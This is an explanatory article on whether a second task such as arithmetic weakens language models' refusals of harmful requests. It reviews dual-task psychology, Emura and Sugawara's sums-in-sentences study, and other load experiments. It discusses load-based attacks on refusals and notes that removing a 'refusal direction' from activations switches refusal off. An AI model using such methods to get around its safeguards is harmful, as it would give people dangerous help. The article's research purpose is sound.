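# Does Doing Arithmetic at the Same Time Weaken a Language Model's Refusals?

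## What is a dual-task experiment, and what could a language model run short of?

In a dual-task experiment, a subject does two tasks at the same time, and the experimenter compares the result with how the subject does on one task alone. Psychologists have studied people this way for more than a century. Researchers have recently begun to run similar experiments on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and a dual-task experiment could test this behaviour.

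Suppose a chatbot declines to tell a user how to make a nerve agent, but does not decline when the user sends the same request with a set of ten-digit numbers to add up. The addition might have used up something that the model needs in order to recognise and refuse the request. But the new message is also longer, looks more like homework, and carries an extra instruction to produce an answer. Any of these could have changed the outcome without the model running short of anything.

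### How the experiment works with people

In the basic design, the experimenter measures performance on task A alone, task B alone, and both together. Interference is the drop in performance on one task from adding the other. Experimenters often vary how demanding the second task is, called its load, by using one-digit or five-digit addition, for example. Interference that grows with load is harder to attribute to the mere presence of a second task. They also have to score both tasks, since a subject can keep up performance on one by neglecting the other.

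The operation span task, which the psychologists Marilyn Turner and Randall Engle introduced in 1989, is a good example because it uses arithmetic. It inspired the experiment in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026), which mixes sums into sentences. In the human version, a participant sees a line such as "(3 × 4) + 11 = 20? BEAR". The participant reads the problem aloud, judges whether the answer is right (it isn't, the answer is 23), and then reads and memorises the word. After two to six of these lines, the participant tries to recall all the words in order. Remembering a few words is easy by itself, but here the arithmetic repeatedly interrupts any attempt to rehearse them.

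According to *About the Distinction between Working Memory and Short-Term Memory*, solving problems while memorising a list disrupts the memorising only slightly. The psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch built part of their theory of working memory on that result. If one system handled both storage and reasoning, the two tasks should interfere with each other much more than they do.

Even a large drop in performance has to be measured against the right baseline. Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, warned that performance on a task alone is often a poor one. People who must prepare for two tasks prepare less well for each, which slows them down even if the tasks never compete while they are under way. His remedy was to keep both tasks in every condition and vary only how closely they overlap in time. The equivalent control for a language model is the same message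 with the same sums, plus an instruction to ignore them.

### One teller, or a shared supply

Psychologists have two main families of theory about what goes wrong when people do two things at once, and these lead to different predictions about a language model's refusals.

Pashler argued for a bottleneck, a mental operation that can serve only one task at a time, so the other task has to wait. His main evidence is the psychological refractory period effect. When a person responds to two signals a fraction of a second apart, the second response gets slower as the gap between the signals shrinks, often by nearly a millisecond for each millisecond removed. The effect persists when one response is spoken and the other is made with the foot, which rules out a simple clash between the hands. It almost disappears when the first signal requires no response. Pashler placed the bottleneck at the choice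 of a response, and probably at memory retrieval too, while much of perception continues in parallel.

Kahneman (1973), in *Attention and Effort*, proposed that people have a limited general capacity for mental work, which they can divide among their activities with considerable freedom. He suggested that a friend asked to do hard mental arithmetic while out walking will very likely stop walking, although the two activities have almost nothing in common. He also drew on a 1967 experiment by Steven Keele, whose subjects turned off a series of lights while counting backward by ones, threes or sevens. Doing two easy tasks together took somewhat less time than doing them separately, but doing two hard tasks together took much more.

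In a capacity theory, interference depends only on how much the two tasks demand in total, so any sufficiently hard task should weaken the chatbot's refusals, whether it is addition, translation or sorting a list. In a bottleneck theory, interference depends on whether the tasks need the same mechanism at the same moment. Addition would then weaken refusals only if the model uses that same mechanism to recognise a harmful request.

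Experiments on people have not clearly distinguished between the theories. In an experiment by Don Trumbo and Merrill Noble that Kahneman discusses, people learned nonsense syllables while doing one of several other tasks. Pressing any button they liked every three seconds disrupted the learning, but working out the pattern in a series of lights, which sounds harder, had no clear effect. This favours a bottleneck at the choice of a response. Kahneman replied that choosing freely takes more effort than it appears to, citing other studies in which it made people's pupils widen, though he admitted that this reasoning was "hardly conclusive". He thought neither kind of model was adequate alone. Much later, *Queuing or sharing?* re-examined the best evidence for a single bottleneck, including the millisecond-for-millisecond delay, and found most of it equally consistent with a simple resource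 model.

In education research, the cognitive load theory of psychologist John Sweller and his colleagues separates intrinsic load, which comes from the material (roughly, how many connected parts a learner has to handle at once), from extraneous load, which comes from how it is presented. Ten-digit addition has more intrinsic load than one-digit addition. Scattering the digits between the words of an unrelated sentence adds extraneous load without changing the sum. An experimenter who makes the sums longer and their presentation messier at the same time cannot tell which change affected a model's refusals.

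### Why interference does not prove a shared resource

Both families attribute interference to scarcity. Either some step can handle only one task at a time, or the tasks together need more capacity than is available. But two tasks can also interfere when nothing is scarce. Navon and Miller (1986), in *The Role of Outcome Conflict in Dual-Task Interference*, compared this to cross talk on the telephone, where two calls can disrupt each other even when plenty of lines are free, because the signal leaks between the wires.

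Their experiment shows how to look for such leaks. Forty-two students watched a screen with words arranged in a cross, and searched one arm for boys' names and the other for city names. Sometimes a city name appeared in the arm where they were looking for boys' names. Rejecting "Boston" as a boy's name is no harder than rejecting any other unrelated word, and when students searched only one arm, such words made no comparable difference. When they searched both arms, the misplaced city names slowed them down significantly. Even words merely related to the other target, such as the name of a state, had this effect. A theory of limited resources does not predict this slowing, because the words did not make either search harder on its own. In a second experiment, with letters and digits, the kind of search that was easier alone became the harder kind when students had to do two searches together.

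This shows that cross talk exists, but it doesn't rule out resources. Navon and Miller thought the methods of the day made it almost impossible to tell which of the two had caused any particular case of interference. Navon had already made a broader complaint in *Resources-a theoretical soup stone?* (1984). He argued that the notion of a resource tends to reinforce itself, and that many effects people read as signs of a limited resource are just as likely without one.

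If remembering a string of digits uses capacity that another task needs, it should impair that task more as the task gets harder. Pashler reviewed experiments of this sort and found that remembering digits slowed people by a modest amount that stayed roughly constant across levels of difficulty. He concluded that the digits probably did not use up processing capacity at all, and that rehearsing them had instead kept people from rehearsing the instructions for the other task. The same test could be applied to refusals. If arithmetic uses capacity that refusing needs, it should weaken refusals of borderline requests more than refusals of blatant ones, because borderline requests presumably take more judgement. But Navon shows that tests based on this kind of interaction between difficulty and resources also work only under severe constraints, so a positive result would be suggestive at best.

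Memory researchers have the same dispute. In *What Limits Working Memory Capacity?*, Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues (2016) weigh three explanations for why people can hold so little in mind: memories decay with time, they share a limited resource, or they interfere with one another. According to the University of Zurich's *The Capacity Limit of Working Memory*, decay is "probably not" the cause, a limited resource is a "maybe", and interference is responsible "probably to a large degree".

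For the chatbot, cross talk is a serious alternative to the resource account. A page of sums may make the whole message look like schoolwork, so that the model treats the harmful request as another exercise. This would still be interference in the sense used here, because one task would worsen the result on the other, even if the model had not run out of anything.

### What a transformer could run short of

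Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, pieces about as long as a short word, and produces one token at a time. It runs through the same fixed stack of layers for each token, whether the next one is "the" or the last digit of a difficult sum. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta with downloadable weights, has 32 layers. Each layer gathers information from earlier tokens in a step called attention, then does further calculation on it.

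The attention step works with weights. Each attention unit, or head, gives every earlier token *i* a score *s*ᵢ and turns the scores into weights by the rule

*a*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ).

The weights always sum to one, so a head that gives more weight to some tokens must give less to others.

Each token the model produces becomes part of its input, so the model can write down an intermediate result and look it up later, as a person does with pencil and paper. Reasoning models make heavy use of this, writing a reasoning trace that can run to thousands of tokens before the final answer.

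Four things in this picture might be scarce.

**Computation per token.** The number of layers limits how many sequential steps a model can carry out before it must produce a token. If it had to finish a sum and assess a request in the same pass, the two tasks could interfere with each other. But a model that writes out the sum before turning to the request uses all its layers again for each new token, so doing the sum first doesn't reduce the computation available per token for the request.

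**Attention.** Suppose an attention head gives a score of 5 to the word that marks a request as dangerous, and 0 to every other token. The word gets about 60% of the attention weight among 100 other tokens but only about 13% among 1,000, so extra text can dilute a signal. But with a score of 12, the word would keep over 99% even among 1,000 others, and a model has many heads, which can attend to different things. This simple kind of dilution comes from the amount of text, so sums that the model ignores could cause it as well as sums that it solves.

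**Room in the internal representation.** Between layers, a model carries what it has computed for each token as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Interpretability researchers have found evidence that models represent more concepts than the list has numbers, by letting the concepts overlap slightly. When many concepts are active at once, the overlap could make a weak one harder to distinguish. That would be a kind of limit, but it would come from interference, as in Navon and Miller's leaking telephone lines, rather than from a supply running out.

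A model could run short of **reasoning tokens**. Developers and users often cap the length of a reasoning trace, and long arithmetic can reach the cap before the model has considered the request. This is the most literal of the four shortages and the easiest to check, because anyone with access to the trace can count the tokens. It applies only if the trace is capped or the model tends to stop at a certain length.

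Nothing on this list quite matches what Kahneman meant by effort. He tied effort to bodily arousal, which he could track from second to second by measuring the width of the pupil. In his theory, a harder task raises arousal and so increases the supply of capacity, but never by quite enough, so performance starts to slip well before the person reaches an absolute limit. He also thought people had little voluntary control over effort, since nobody can try as hard to remember four digits as they must to multiply 83 by 27. A transformer's pass through its layers has no arousal and no supply of capacity that lags behind demand. The closest equivalent is the length of a reasoning trace, which can grow with the difficulty of a problem. The concept is unclear even for people, as *Is attention really effort?* (2018) points out that Kahneman's book never clearly defines it. Anyone who claims that arithmetic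 "overloads" a model therefore has to specify what runs out.

### What counts as a refusal

Models learn to refuse in training, usually after they have learned to predict text. Developers show a model examples of good answers, including refusals, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. The details differ a lot between models, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes how several were trained. DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, had a stage of reinforcement learning that used a safety scorer trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. Two smaller models learned by imitating about 800,000 of DeepSeek-R1's outputs and had no documented safety training of their own. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was trained with a method called deliberative alignment, which teaches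 a model to recall written safety policies in its trace and reason about them. A second task that interrupts reasoning might plausibly matter more for GPT-OSS-20B than for a model that has learned refusal only as a habit.

Chat models and reasoning models also decide whether to refuse at different points. A chat model that writes no trace begins its visible answer at once, so it must decide before its first token, according to Yamaguchi and colleagues. If the user's message contains sums, the model has read them by then but has not written out any working. A reasoning model may have written pages of arithmetic before it decides.

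Researchers count refusals in several ways that are easy to mix up. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, often after several tries. If a model has a refusal rate of 90% and each try is independent, an attacker with ten tries per request will have an attack success rate of about 65%.

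A model that fails to refuse doesn't always give a harmful answer. If it is also doing sums, it might return the totals and skip the request, or answer the request with nonsense. A simple count of refusals would treat a muddled answer and a usable one alike. Yamaguchi and colleagues used StrongREJECT, a tool that scores each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether the model refused and, if it didn't, how specific and convincing the answer was.

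The experiment should also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. If arithmetic lowered refusals of harmful and harmless requests by similar amounts, the model might have become more willing to answer everything. If only refusals of harmful requests fell, it would seem more likely that the model had become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Researchers can also measure the tendency to refuse inside the model. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in a chat model is controlled by a single direction in its activations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. To find this refusal direction, researchers subtract the model's average activations for requests it fulfils from its average activations for requests it refuses. How far a new request's activations point along the direction gives a graded measure of the tendency to refuse.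 Removing that component from the activations reliably switched refusal off in chat models, with little harm to their other abilities. In a dual-task experiment, this measure could reveal an effect that refusal rates miss, because it might fall when the model does arithmetic even if the model still refuses every harmful request.

Such a fall would mean more in some models than in others. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the direction from four reasoning models, harmful answers increased in all of them, but less reliably than in chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically dropped by 5 to 30%. In those models the direction also seems to be involved in general reasoning, so even addition might shift the reading without making a refusal less likely.

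## What did the study that paired arithmetic with sentences find?

Emura and Sugawara asked whether language models misread absurd sentences more often under mental load, as people do. They used arithmetic to create the load. People who read "The cocktail blended the bartender" may think that the bartender blended the cocktail, because they trust their knowledge of the world over the grammar of the sentence. Psycholinguists call this rational inference. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' July 2026 conference.

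### Sums between the words

The sentences came from GELP, a dataset that Asami and Sugawara (2024) built for *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?* to study misreading in people and in small models. Each sentence joins a target clause, such as the one about the cocktail, to two unrelated clauses. Half of the targets are plausible, and the other half have their nouns swapped to make them absurd. The targets come in eight grammatical constructions, including the active, the passive and the dative ("The chef sent the friend to the gift"). Each combination of plausibility and construction has 160 items, which gives 2 × 8 × 160 = 2,560 pairs of a sentence and a yes/no question. The right answer is "yes" for half of the questions.

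Emura and Sugawara then generated random sums and put one piece of a sum after each word, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender x5633", where "x5633" is a label for the answer. They used ten types of sum, each adding two or three numbers of 1, 3, 5, 10 or 30 digits.

Each model did three tasks. In the single task, it read the plain sentence and answered the question. In the noisy single task, it read the sentence with the sums mixed in and was told to ignore them. In the dual task, it read the same mixture, solved the sums and answered the question. The noisy single task was the matched control for the dual task.

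The seven models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, DeepSeek-V3, Meta's Llama-3.3 and Google's Gemma-3. All date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and o3-mini and o4-mini are reasoning models. To qualify, a model had to answer at least 70% of the questions about implausible sentences correctly in the single task and solve at least 80% of the easiest sums in the dual task. GPT-3.5-turbo did not qualify.

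Emura and Sugawara also removed a good deal of data before the analysis. For each model, they dropped any construction on which it scored below 80% in the single task. This removed two of the eight constructions for every model, plus one more for DeepSeek-V3 and three more for Gemma-3. They also dropped any type of sum that a model got wrong more than 40% of the time. They kept only the remaining trials that had correct sums and a readable answer to the question.

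These rules make sure that a model was doing both tasks, but they also exclude the hardest sums. GPT-4o solved 99% of the easiest sums, 50% of those with three 10-digit numbers and 4% of those with three 30-digit numbers, so neither of the harder types counts towards its results. The rules also exclude all of Llama-3.3's 30-digit sums.

### The plausibility gap

The main measure is how much better a model does on plausible sentences than on implausible ones. For each item and each task,

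Δ(task) = accuracy(plausible, task) − accuracy(implausible, task).

Two further subtractions show how much wider this gap is in the dual task than in the other two:

*D*ᴰˢ = Δ(dual) − Δ(single)

*D*ᴰᴺ = Δ(dual) − Δ(noisy single)

Both contrasts are zero if solving sums lowers accuracy equally on plausible and implausible sentences, and positive only if it lowers accuracy more on implausible ones. *D*ᴰᴺ is the more informative contrast because the digits in the sentence are the same on both sides of the subtraction. Emura and Sugawara used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the median of each contrast was above zero.

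They also ran a small version with people, who saw the sentence word by word and typed in the answer at the end of each sum. Only the easiest sums were manageable. The results show how the contrasts work:

| Task | Plausible | Implausible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Noisy single | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Dual | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.07 |

Before rounding, the gaps are 0.025, 0.035 and 0.064, so *D*ᴰˢ is 0.039 and *D*ᴰᴺ is 0.029. Both have the expected sign. But only 14 of the 33 recruits passed the screening, and Emura and Sugawara ran no statistical test because the sample was too small. At 65 trials each, 14 people produce at most 910 trials, or about 150 for each of the six accuracy figures in the table. Even if every trial counted and all were independent, the standard error of *D*ᴰᴺ would be about 0.06, twice the size of the effect. The table gives better evidence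 of a general loss, since accuracy was lower in the dual task than in the single task by 13 points on plausible sentences and 17 points on implausible ones.

### Three models changed and four did not

As Emura and Sugawara had predicted, GPT-4o did worse on implausible sentences in the dual task than in either of the other tasks in four of the six remaining constructions. The same was true of o3-mini and o4-mini, but both stayed close to 100% accuracy throughout, so even their statistically significant shifts were small.

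GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 also misread more implausible sentences when the text contained sums. But the increase was about the same whether they had to solve the sums or could ignore them. Solving the sums clearly added errors only on questions whose right answer was "yes".

Emura and Sugawara conclude that the load of an extra task, rather than the length of the input alone, constrains the models' resources. The overall results support this for at most three of the seven models. The other four may not have ignored the sums in the noisy single task. A transformer runs every digit through all its layers whatever its instructions, so that task may have loaded them almost as heavily as the dual task. But this explanation makes the resource account hard to test, since the account would then fit the results whether or not the two tasks differed.

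Emura and Sugawara do not know why the models differ, and list this first among the study's limits. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are closely related but gave opposite results. The researchers tried OLMo, an open model whose intermediate versions are public, to see whether the behavior develops during training, but even the finished model could not solve the sums in the dual task.

Models can also start to rely on plausibility without a second task. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on sentences with nested clauses, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". The sentences had up to six levels of nesting. Without a reasoning trace, the models did about equally well on plausible and implausible sentences at one or two levels. The two scores diverged from three levels, and the average gap was over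 nine points by six.

In GELP, however, Asami and Sugawara lengthened sentences by adding simple clauses, which lowered accuracy without making plausibility matter more. Emura and Sugawara rely on that contrast when they attribute their own result to the second task. The nested sentences suggest a broader explanation, that models rely on plausibility whenever the grammar is hard to follow. Putting a plus sign between "cocktail" and "blended" could also make the grammar hard to follow.

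The errors fit this reading. GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini failed most often on datives and on sentences like "The uncle bought the nephew for the toy", and GPT-4o often failed on passives as well. Without its small grammatical words, "The bartender was blended by the cocktail" becomes "bartender blend cocktail", which describes a plausible event. The models seem to have kept the main words in order but lost the words that reversed their meaning.

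### How closely the control matches the dual task

The noisy single task and the dual task use identical sentences, but the dual task instructs the model to solve the sums and also to put the quality of its arithmetic ahead of its answer about the sentence. A model that does worse on the sentence may simply be following that instruction. The model must also write out every sum with its result before it answers the question, so its answer comes after a stretch of digits that it doesn't write in the noisy single task.

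This order matters for the resource account, because sums that the model has already written out take no computation away from its answer. Any competition for computation would have to happen earlier, while the model reads the words and digits together, or during the private reasoning of o3-mini and o4-mini. People, by contrast, had to stop and add in the middle of the sentence. Emura and Sugawara warn that premature comparisons between models and people could lead researchers to mistake quirks of the method for effects of cognition.

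The best evidence for an effect of load is that errors peaked with the longest numbers. Emura and Sugawara counted the implausible items that a model got right in the single and noisy single tasks but wrong in the dual task. For GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, the share of such items was highest with 30-digit sums. They took this as a sign that load grows with the size of the numbers.

However, longer numbers also require more writing between the question and the answer. The cocktail sentence contains three complete sums, which take about a dozen digits to write out with their results in the single-digit version and about 270 in the 30-digit version. The peak could therefore come from harder arithmetic or from a longer interruption. The count also leaves out items that changed from wrong in the noisy single task to right in the dual task, so random changes in some answers would be enough to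 put it above zero.

An earlier version of the study gives a better idea of how much solving the sums adds. Emura and Sugawara published it in Japanese as *二重課題は言語モデルの合理的な言語理解ストラテジーを促進する* ("Dual tasks promote rational comprehension strategies in language models"; 江村 and 菅原, 2025). They tested only GPT-4o, with somewhat different prompts and with numbers of one or three digits. The plausibility gap was 0.14 in the single task, 0.23 to 0.26 in the noisy single task, and 0.29 to 0.31 in the dual task. Depending on the type of sum, just over half to three quarters of the increase from the single task to the dual task was already present when GPT-4o only had to ignore the sums.

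That paper found no marked difference between the noisy single and dual tasks, listed this as a limitation, and proposed heavier loads as the next step. The 2026 study added heavier loads but still cautions that a different baseline or format might give different results. It suggests interrupting the sentences with meaningless separators instead of numbers.

### The drift towards "yes"

The errors that GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini made only in the dual task were more common when the right answer was "no". Emura and Sugawara call this a bias towards affirmative answers and compare it to acquiescence, people's tendency to agree with what a survey asks them. They suggest that both people and models lose some of the functions that support "rejection" when resources are short. If that were true in general, it might extend to rejecting harmful requests.

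A model can wrongly answer "yes" because it misread the sentence, without any tendency to agree. For example, a model that reads "The cocktail blended the bartender" with the nouns swapped will wrongly answer "no" to "Did the cocktail blend the bartender?" and wrongly answer "yes" to "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?" A model that is merely biased towards "yes" will get only the second question wrong. The 2026 results contain some of each pattern. Among questions whose right answer was "yes", the plausibility gap widened in the dual task for all seven models because they wrongly answered "no" about implausible sentences. An overall bias towards "yes" would have narrowed the gap.

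Emura and Sugawara's Japanese paper has the accuracy figures needed to tell the two patterns apart for GPT-4o. The table covers only implausible sentences. Its last column can be calculated from the other two because the questions were split evenly between the two answers.

| Task | Accuracy when "yes" is right | Accuracy when "no" is right | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
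| Noisy single | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Dual | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

Adding sums that GPT-4o could ignore raised its share of "yes" answers by about 18 points, and having to solve them added only two or three more. The added effect of solving them looks more like ordinary misreading, since accuracy fell on both "yes" and "no" questions. GPT-4o mainly became more willing to accept descriptions of things that normally happen, rather than saying "yes" to everything. On plausible sentences, where the false questions described absurd events, the sums it could ignore lowered its accuracy on "no" questions by just three points, from 0.86 to 0.83.

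Asami and Sugawara had already seen a similar pattern in people who were doing no arithmetic. Their 304 English speakers were right on 96.7% of the items whose answer was "yes" and 76.5% of those whose answer was "no". As the sentences grew from one clause to three, accuracy on "no" items fell from 86.9% to 67.3%, while accuracy on "yes" items stayed at or above 94.5%. They suggest that people under a memory load remember the words but not the structure, and say "yes" because the question repeats words they have just read. The same could happen in a model, because the false questions in GELP reuse the words of the sentence in a different order, but a request for help with a crime has no earlier sentence to match.

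Other research gives little reason to expect models to lean towards "yes" in general. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two labels and then in yes/no form. In English, all five gave more negative answers in the yes/no form, with an increase of 70% for GPT-4o. Most also leaned towards "no" when he asked whether they disagreed, although answering "no" then meant agreeing.

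*A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) found that models tend to answer "no" when they lack the knowledge to answer. If arithmetic just made a model less sure of what it had read, this result suggests the model would answer "no" more often. In the tests in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

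Emura and Sugawara always offered "[Yes] or [No]" in that order, so their data cannot show whether a bias in the answers is a preference for the word, for the option printed first, or for agreeing. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten newer models about moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials, varying the wording, the order of the options and their labels independently. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured the word "no" (0.70 on a scale where 1 is the maximum) but had no clear preference for rejecting what the question proposed. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had almost no preference for either word but a sizeable one (0.42) for the affirmative verdict, whatever label stood for it.

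### Where the safety claim comes from

The study contains no harmful requests, and Emura and Sugawara did not measure refusals. Their questions are about bartenders, chefs and nephews. They connect their work to safety in one sentence of the discussion, writing that limited resources also degrade "some functions, such as safety mechanisms" and citing two earlier papers about attacks on overloaded models, by Nan Xu and colleagues (2024) and Bibek Upadhayay and colleagues (2025). Their own experiment adds no evidence for that claim. A reader who goes straight from the title to the discussion could easily think they had shown that arithmetic weakens refusals.

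The drift towards "yes" does not show whether arithmetic weakens refusals, because answering "no" is different from refusing. A model that says the bartender did not blend the cocktail has done what the user asked. If it had declined to answer, its response would have been discarded under the study's rules as having no readable answer. Huang, by contrast, recorded refusals separately from either verdict.

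*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also gives evidence that judging harm and refusing are separate inside models. It found a direction in models' activations that tracks how harmful a request is and differs from the refusal direction. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction could make models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing along the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without reversing their judgement of the harm. Arithmetic could conceivably disturb either one, but a rise in wrong answers about cocktails doesn't measure either.

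## How much does a second task disturb models in ordinary work?

Researchers have given models a second task during several kinds of harmless work and measured how much worse the models do. If arithmetic barely affects a model's reading or counting, a large effect on its refusals would need its own explanation. These experiments also show that a few unlucky runs, or the extra text alone, can easily be mistaken for the effect of a second task.

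### A few points of accuracy

Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, kept each problem fixed and varied what surrounded it. Their benchmark, CogLoadBench, has maths, context and analogy problems. In the maths problems, someone starts with, for example, 276 tarts, then gives some away and gets others back. In the context problems, the model reads about a chain of five changes between invented substances and must identify which substance came first. In the analogies, it sees how a few two-letter codes change, such as "ho" to "!ho", and must give the next one. Every prompt also contained other problems of the same kind for the model to ignore, nine each for maths and context and four for analogies.

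Some prompts opened with a second task. The memory task was to remember the words TIGER, RED and JULY and repeat them at the end. The counting task was to count how often the word "the" appeared. The arithmetic task was to multiply 34 by 26 "in your head", without showing any working, and report the product at the end. Five models with downloadable weights each attempted 200 problems per condition. They were three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma3-12B and Meta's Llama3.1-8B. The table gives the models' average accuracy in per cent.

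| Problem | No second task | Memory | Counting | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 88.3 | 88.5 | 82.2 | 85.1 |
| Context | 97.2 | 95.9 | 94.8 | 94.3 |
| Analogies | 45.0 | 38.5 | 40.8 | 38.6 |

Doing arithmetic at the same time lowered scores by about three points on the maths and context tasks and six on analogies. Gupta and colleagues suggest that counting and arithmetic lowered maths and context scores more than the memory task did because they require active processing. On analogies, however, remembering three words lowered scores as much as the multiplication did.

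The effect of a second task varied widely between models. Llama3.1-8B got 58.5% of the maths problems right on their own, 70.0% with the multiplication and 73.0% with the memory task. The other four models scored 4.5 to 9.0 points lower with the multiplication. They also scored lower with the memory task, although Llama's gain makes that task look harmless on average. On context problems, two thirds of the average loss came from the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, which fell from 95.0% to 85.5%. Three of the others lost a point or less. A shortage of processing capacity could explain the losses but not Llama's improvement.

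It is also unclear how much multiplying the models did. They gave the product last, after a short explanation and their solution to the main problem, so they could leave the multiplication until everything else was finished. Emura and Sugawara's models, by contrast, wrote out their sums first. Gupta and colleagues scored only the main problem, so a model could make up the product without lowering its score. They also did not test a prompt that included the multiplication but told the model to ignore it. The drops may therefore reflect the extra instruction as much as the arithmetic.

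Other changes to the prompt lowered accuracy far more. Mixing together the sentences of the ten maths problems cut it from 89.5% to 55.1%, and replacing one name in a context problem with "the latter" cut it from 91.3% to 54.4%.

A second task can disturb models more in longer work. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a software test called Switch-SWE, in which switching between unfinished tasks lowered models' solve rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. The drop differed a lot even between two models that did about equally well without switching. GLM-5.3 fell from 49% to 43%, and Kimi K3 fell from 48% to 34.5%.

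An experiment can reveal interference only if the model can do the main task without it. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (Adapala, 2025) introduced a benchmark, the Interleaved Cognitive Evaluation, that adds irrelevant text and topic switches to multi-step reasoning questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 85% of the questions correctly without these additions, and its accuracy fell significantly as the share of irrelevant text rose. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B scored 0% in every condition, including the one with nothing added. Adapala calls this brittleness, but scores that start at 0% can't show any effect of load. For the same reason, a model that never refuses would be useless for testing whether arithmetic weakens refusals.

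### Large effects that did not last

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave models a string of identical items and asked how many there were. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more than half the time. They measured it by asking about longer and longer strings, a procedure they call a scan. Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

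They then placed a second task before the string and asked Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 for both answers. In one task, the model followed a pointer chain, in which each entry leads to the next. In two others, it applied a rule to a row or a grid of digits and reported how many copies of a certain digit would result. Dai and Fan set the row and grid to 60% of the size each model could handle alone. The two controls were a grid of similar length with its answer printed in the prompt and a passage with an easy reading question.

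At first they ran one scan per condition, and the row rule appeared to cut Gemini's counting capacity by 36% and Claude's by 28%. They then scanned six conditions, including counting alone, five times each. The table gives the average capacity as a share of the model's capacity when it only counted.

| Added before the string | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with answer printed (control) | 0.91 | 0.93 |
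| Reading question (control) | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| Pointer chain | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Row rule | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Grid rule | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The effect of the row rule disappeared. Gemini's five scans of counting alone had ranged from 290 to 394 items and averaged 357, so a single low scan could look like a loss of almost a fifth even without a second task. Under the grid rule, Gemini's capacity fell to 0.81 of its value when counting alone, but this was not clearly different from the matched control's 0.91 (*p* = 0.24).

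The pointer chain had a much more reliable effect on Claude. Claude's capacity was between 62 and 64 in all five scans, compared with 91 to 100 for counting alone, and it followed the chain correctly every time. Dai and Fan had originally included the chain as another control, because a model can put its current place in the chain into words and so should not need to hold it the way it holds a count.

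Claude kept most of its counting accuracy under the grid rule but got the grid right only 65% of the time, despite using around 800 reasoning tokens on it. An experimenter who scored only the counting would have seen little interference.

If interference depended only on total demand, as in Kahneman's theory, the grid should have disrupted Claude's count more than the chain did. The result doesn't refute the theory, because Claude may have protected its count by doing worse on the grid. But following a chain and counting a string both require keeping one's place in a sequence, so they could interfere with each other through the kind of cross talk that Navon and Miller described. Dai and Fan warn that their evidence is limited to one second task per model and doesn't distinguish a shared resource from other forms of interference.

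Extra text alone can also greatly reduce a model's capacity. Dai and Fan ran the same conditions on three models with downloadable weights. In Qwen3.6-35B, the two controls required almost no work and the model answered them correctly, yet they reduced counting capacity to 0.56 and 0.52 of its solo value, about as much as the real second tasks did. Without the controls, the loss would have looked like an effect of the second tasks themselves.

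### Measuring load inside the model

Gupta and colleagues tried to measure load directly with an Extraneous Load Score. If load were a single state inside a model, such a measure might show whether refusals weaken as load rises. They record a model's activations while it reads a prompt, before it writes anything, and summarise them in 30 numbers. These describe how large the activations are, how widely they spread, how much they change between layers, and how closely the representation of the final question matches that of the surrounding text. A small neural network then learns to distinguish easier from harder presentations of the same problem and produces a score between 0 and 1.

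The score detects the kinds of load in its training data well. In 99.9% of comparisons on new problems, it was higher for a prompt with a second task than for one without. Gupta and colleagues also fitted a version of the score to the models' actual drops in accuracy. Given two ways of presenting a problem, this version correctly predicted 86.8% of the time which would lower accuracy more.

It did much worse on an unfamiliar kind of load. When they trained it on the benchmark's four other kinds of load, such as extra problems and shuffled sentences, it ranked prompts with second tasks correctly only 45.8% of the time, no better than chance. Four pairs of examples raised this to 97.1%. When they trained it on two of the second tasks, it recognised the third perfectly. Memory, counting and arithmetic must therefore leave some common trace that shuffled sentences do not. That trace could come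 from the load of doing two tasks at once, or equally from the added instruction at the top of the prompt.

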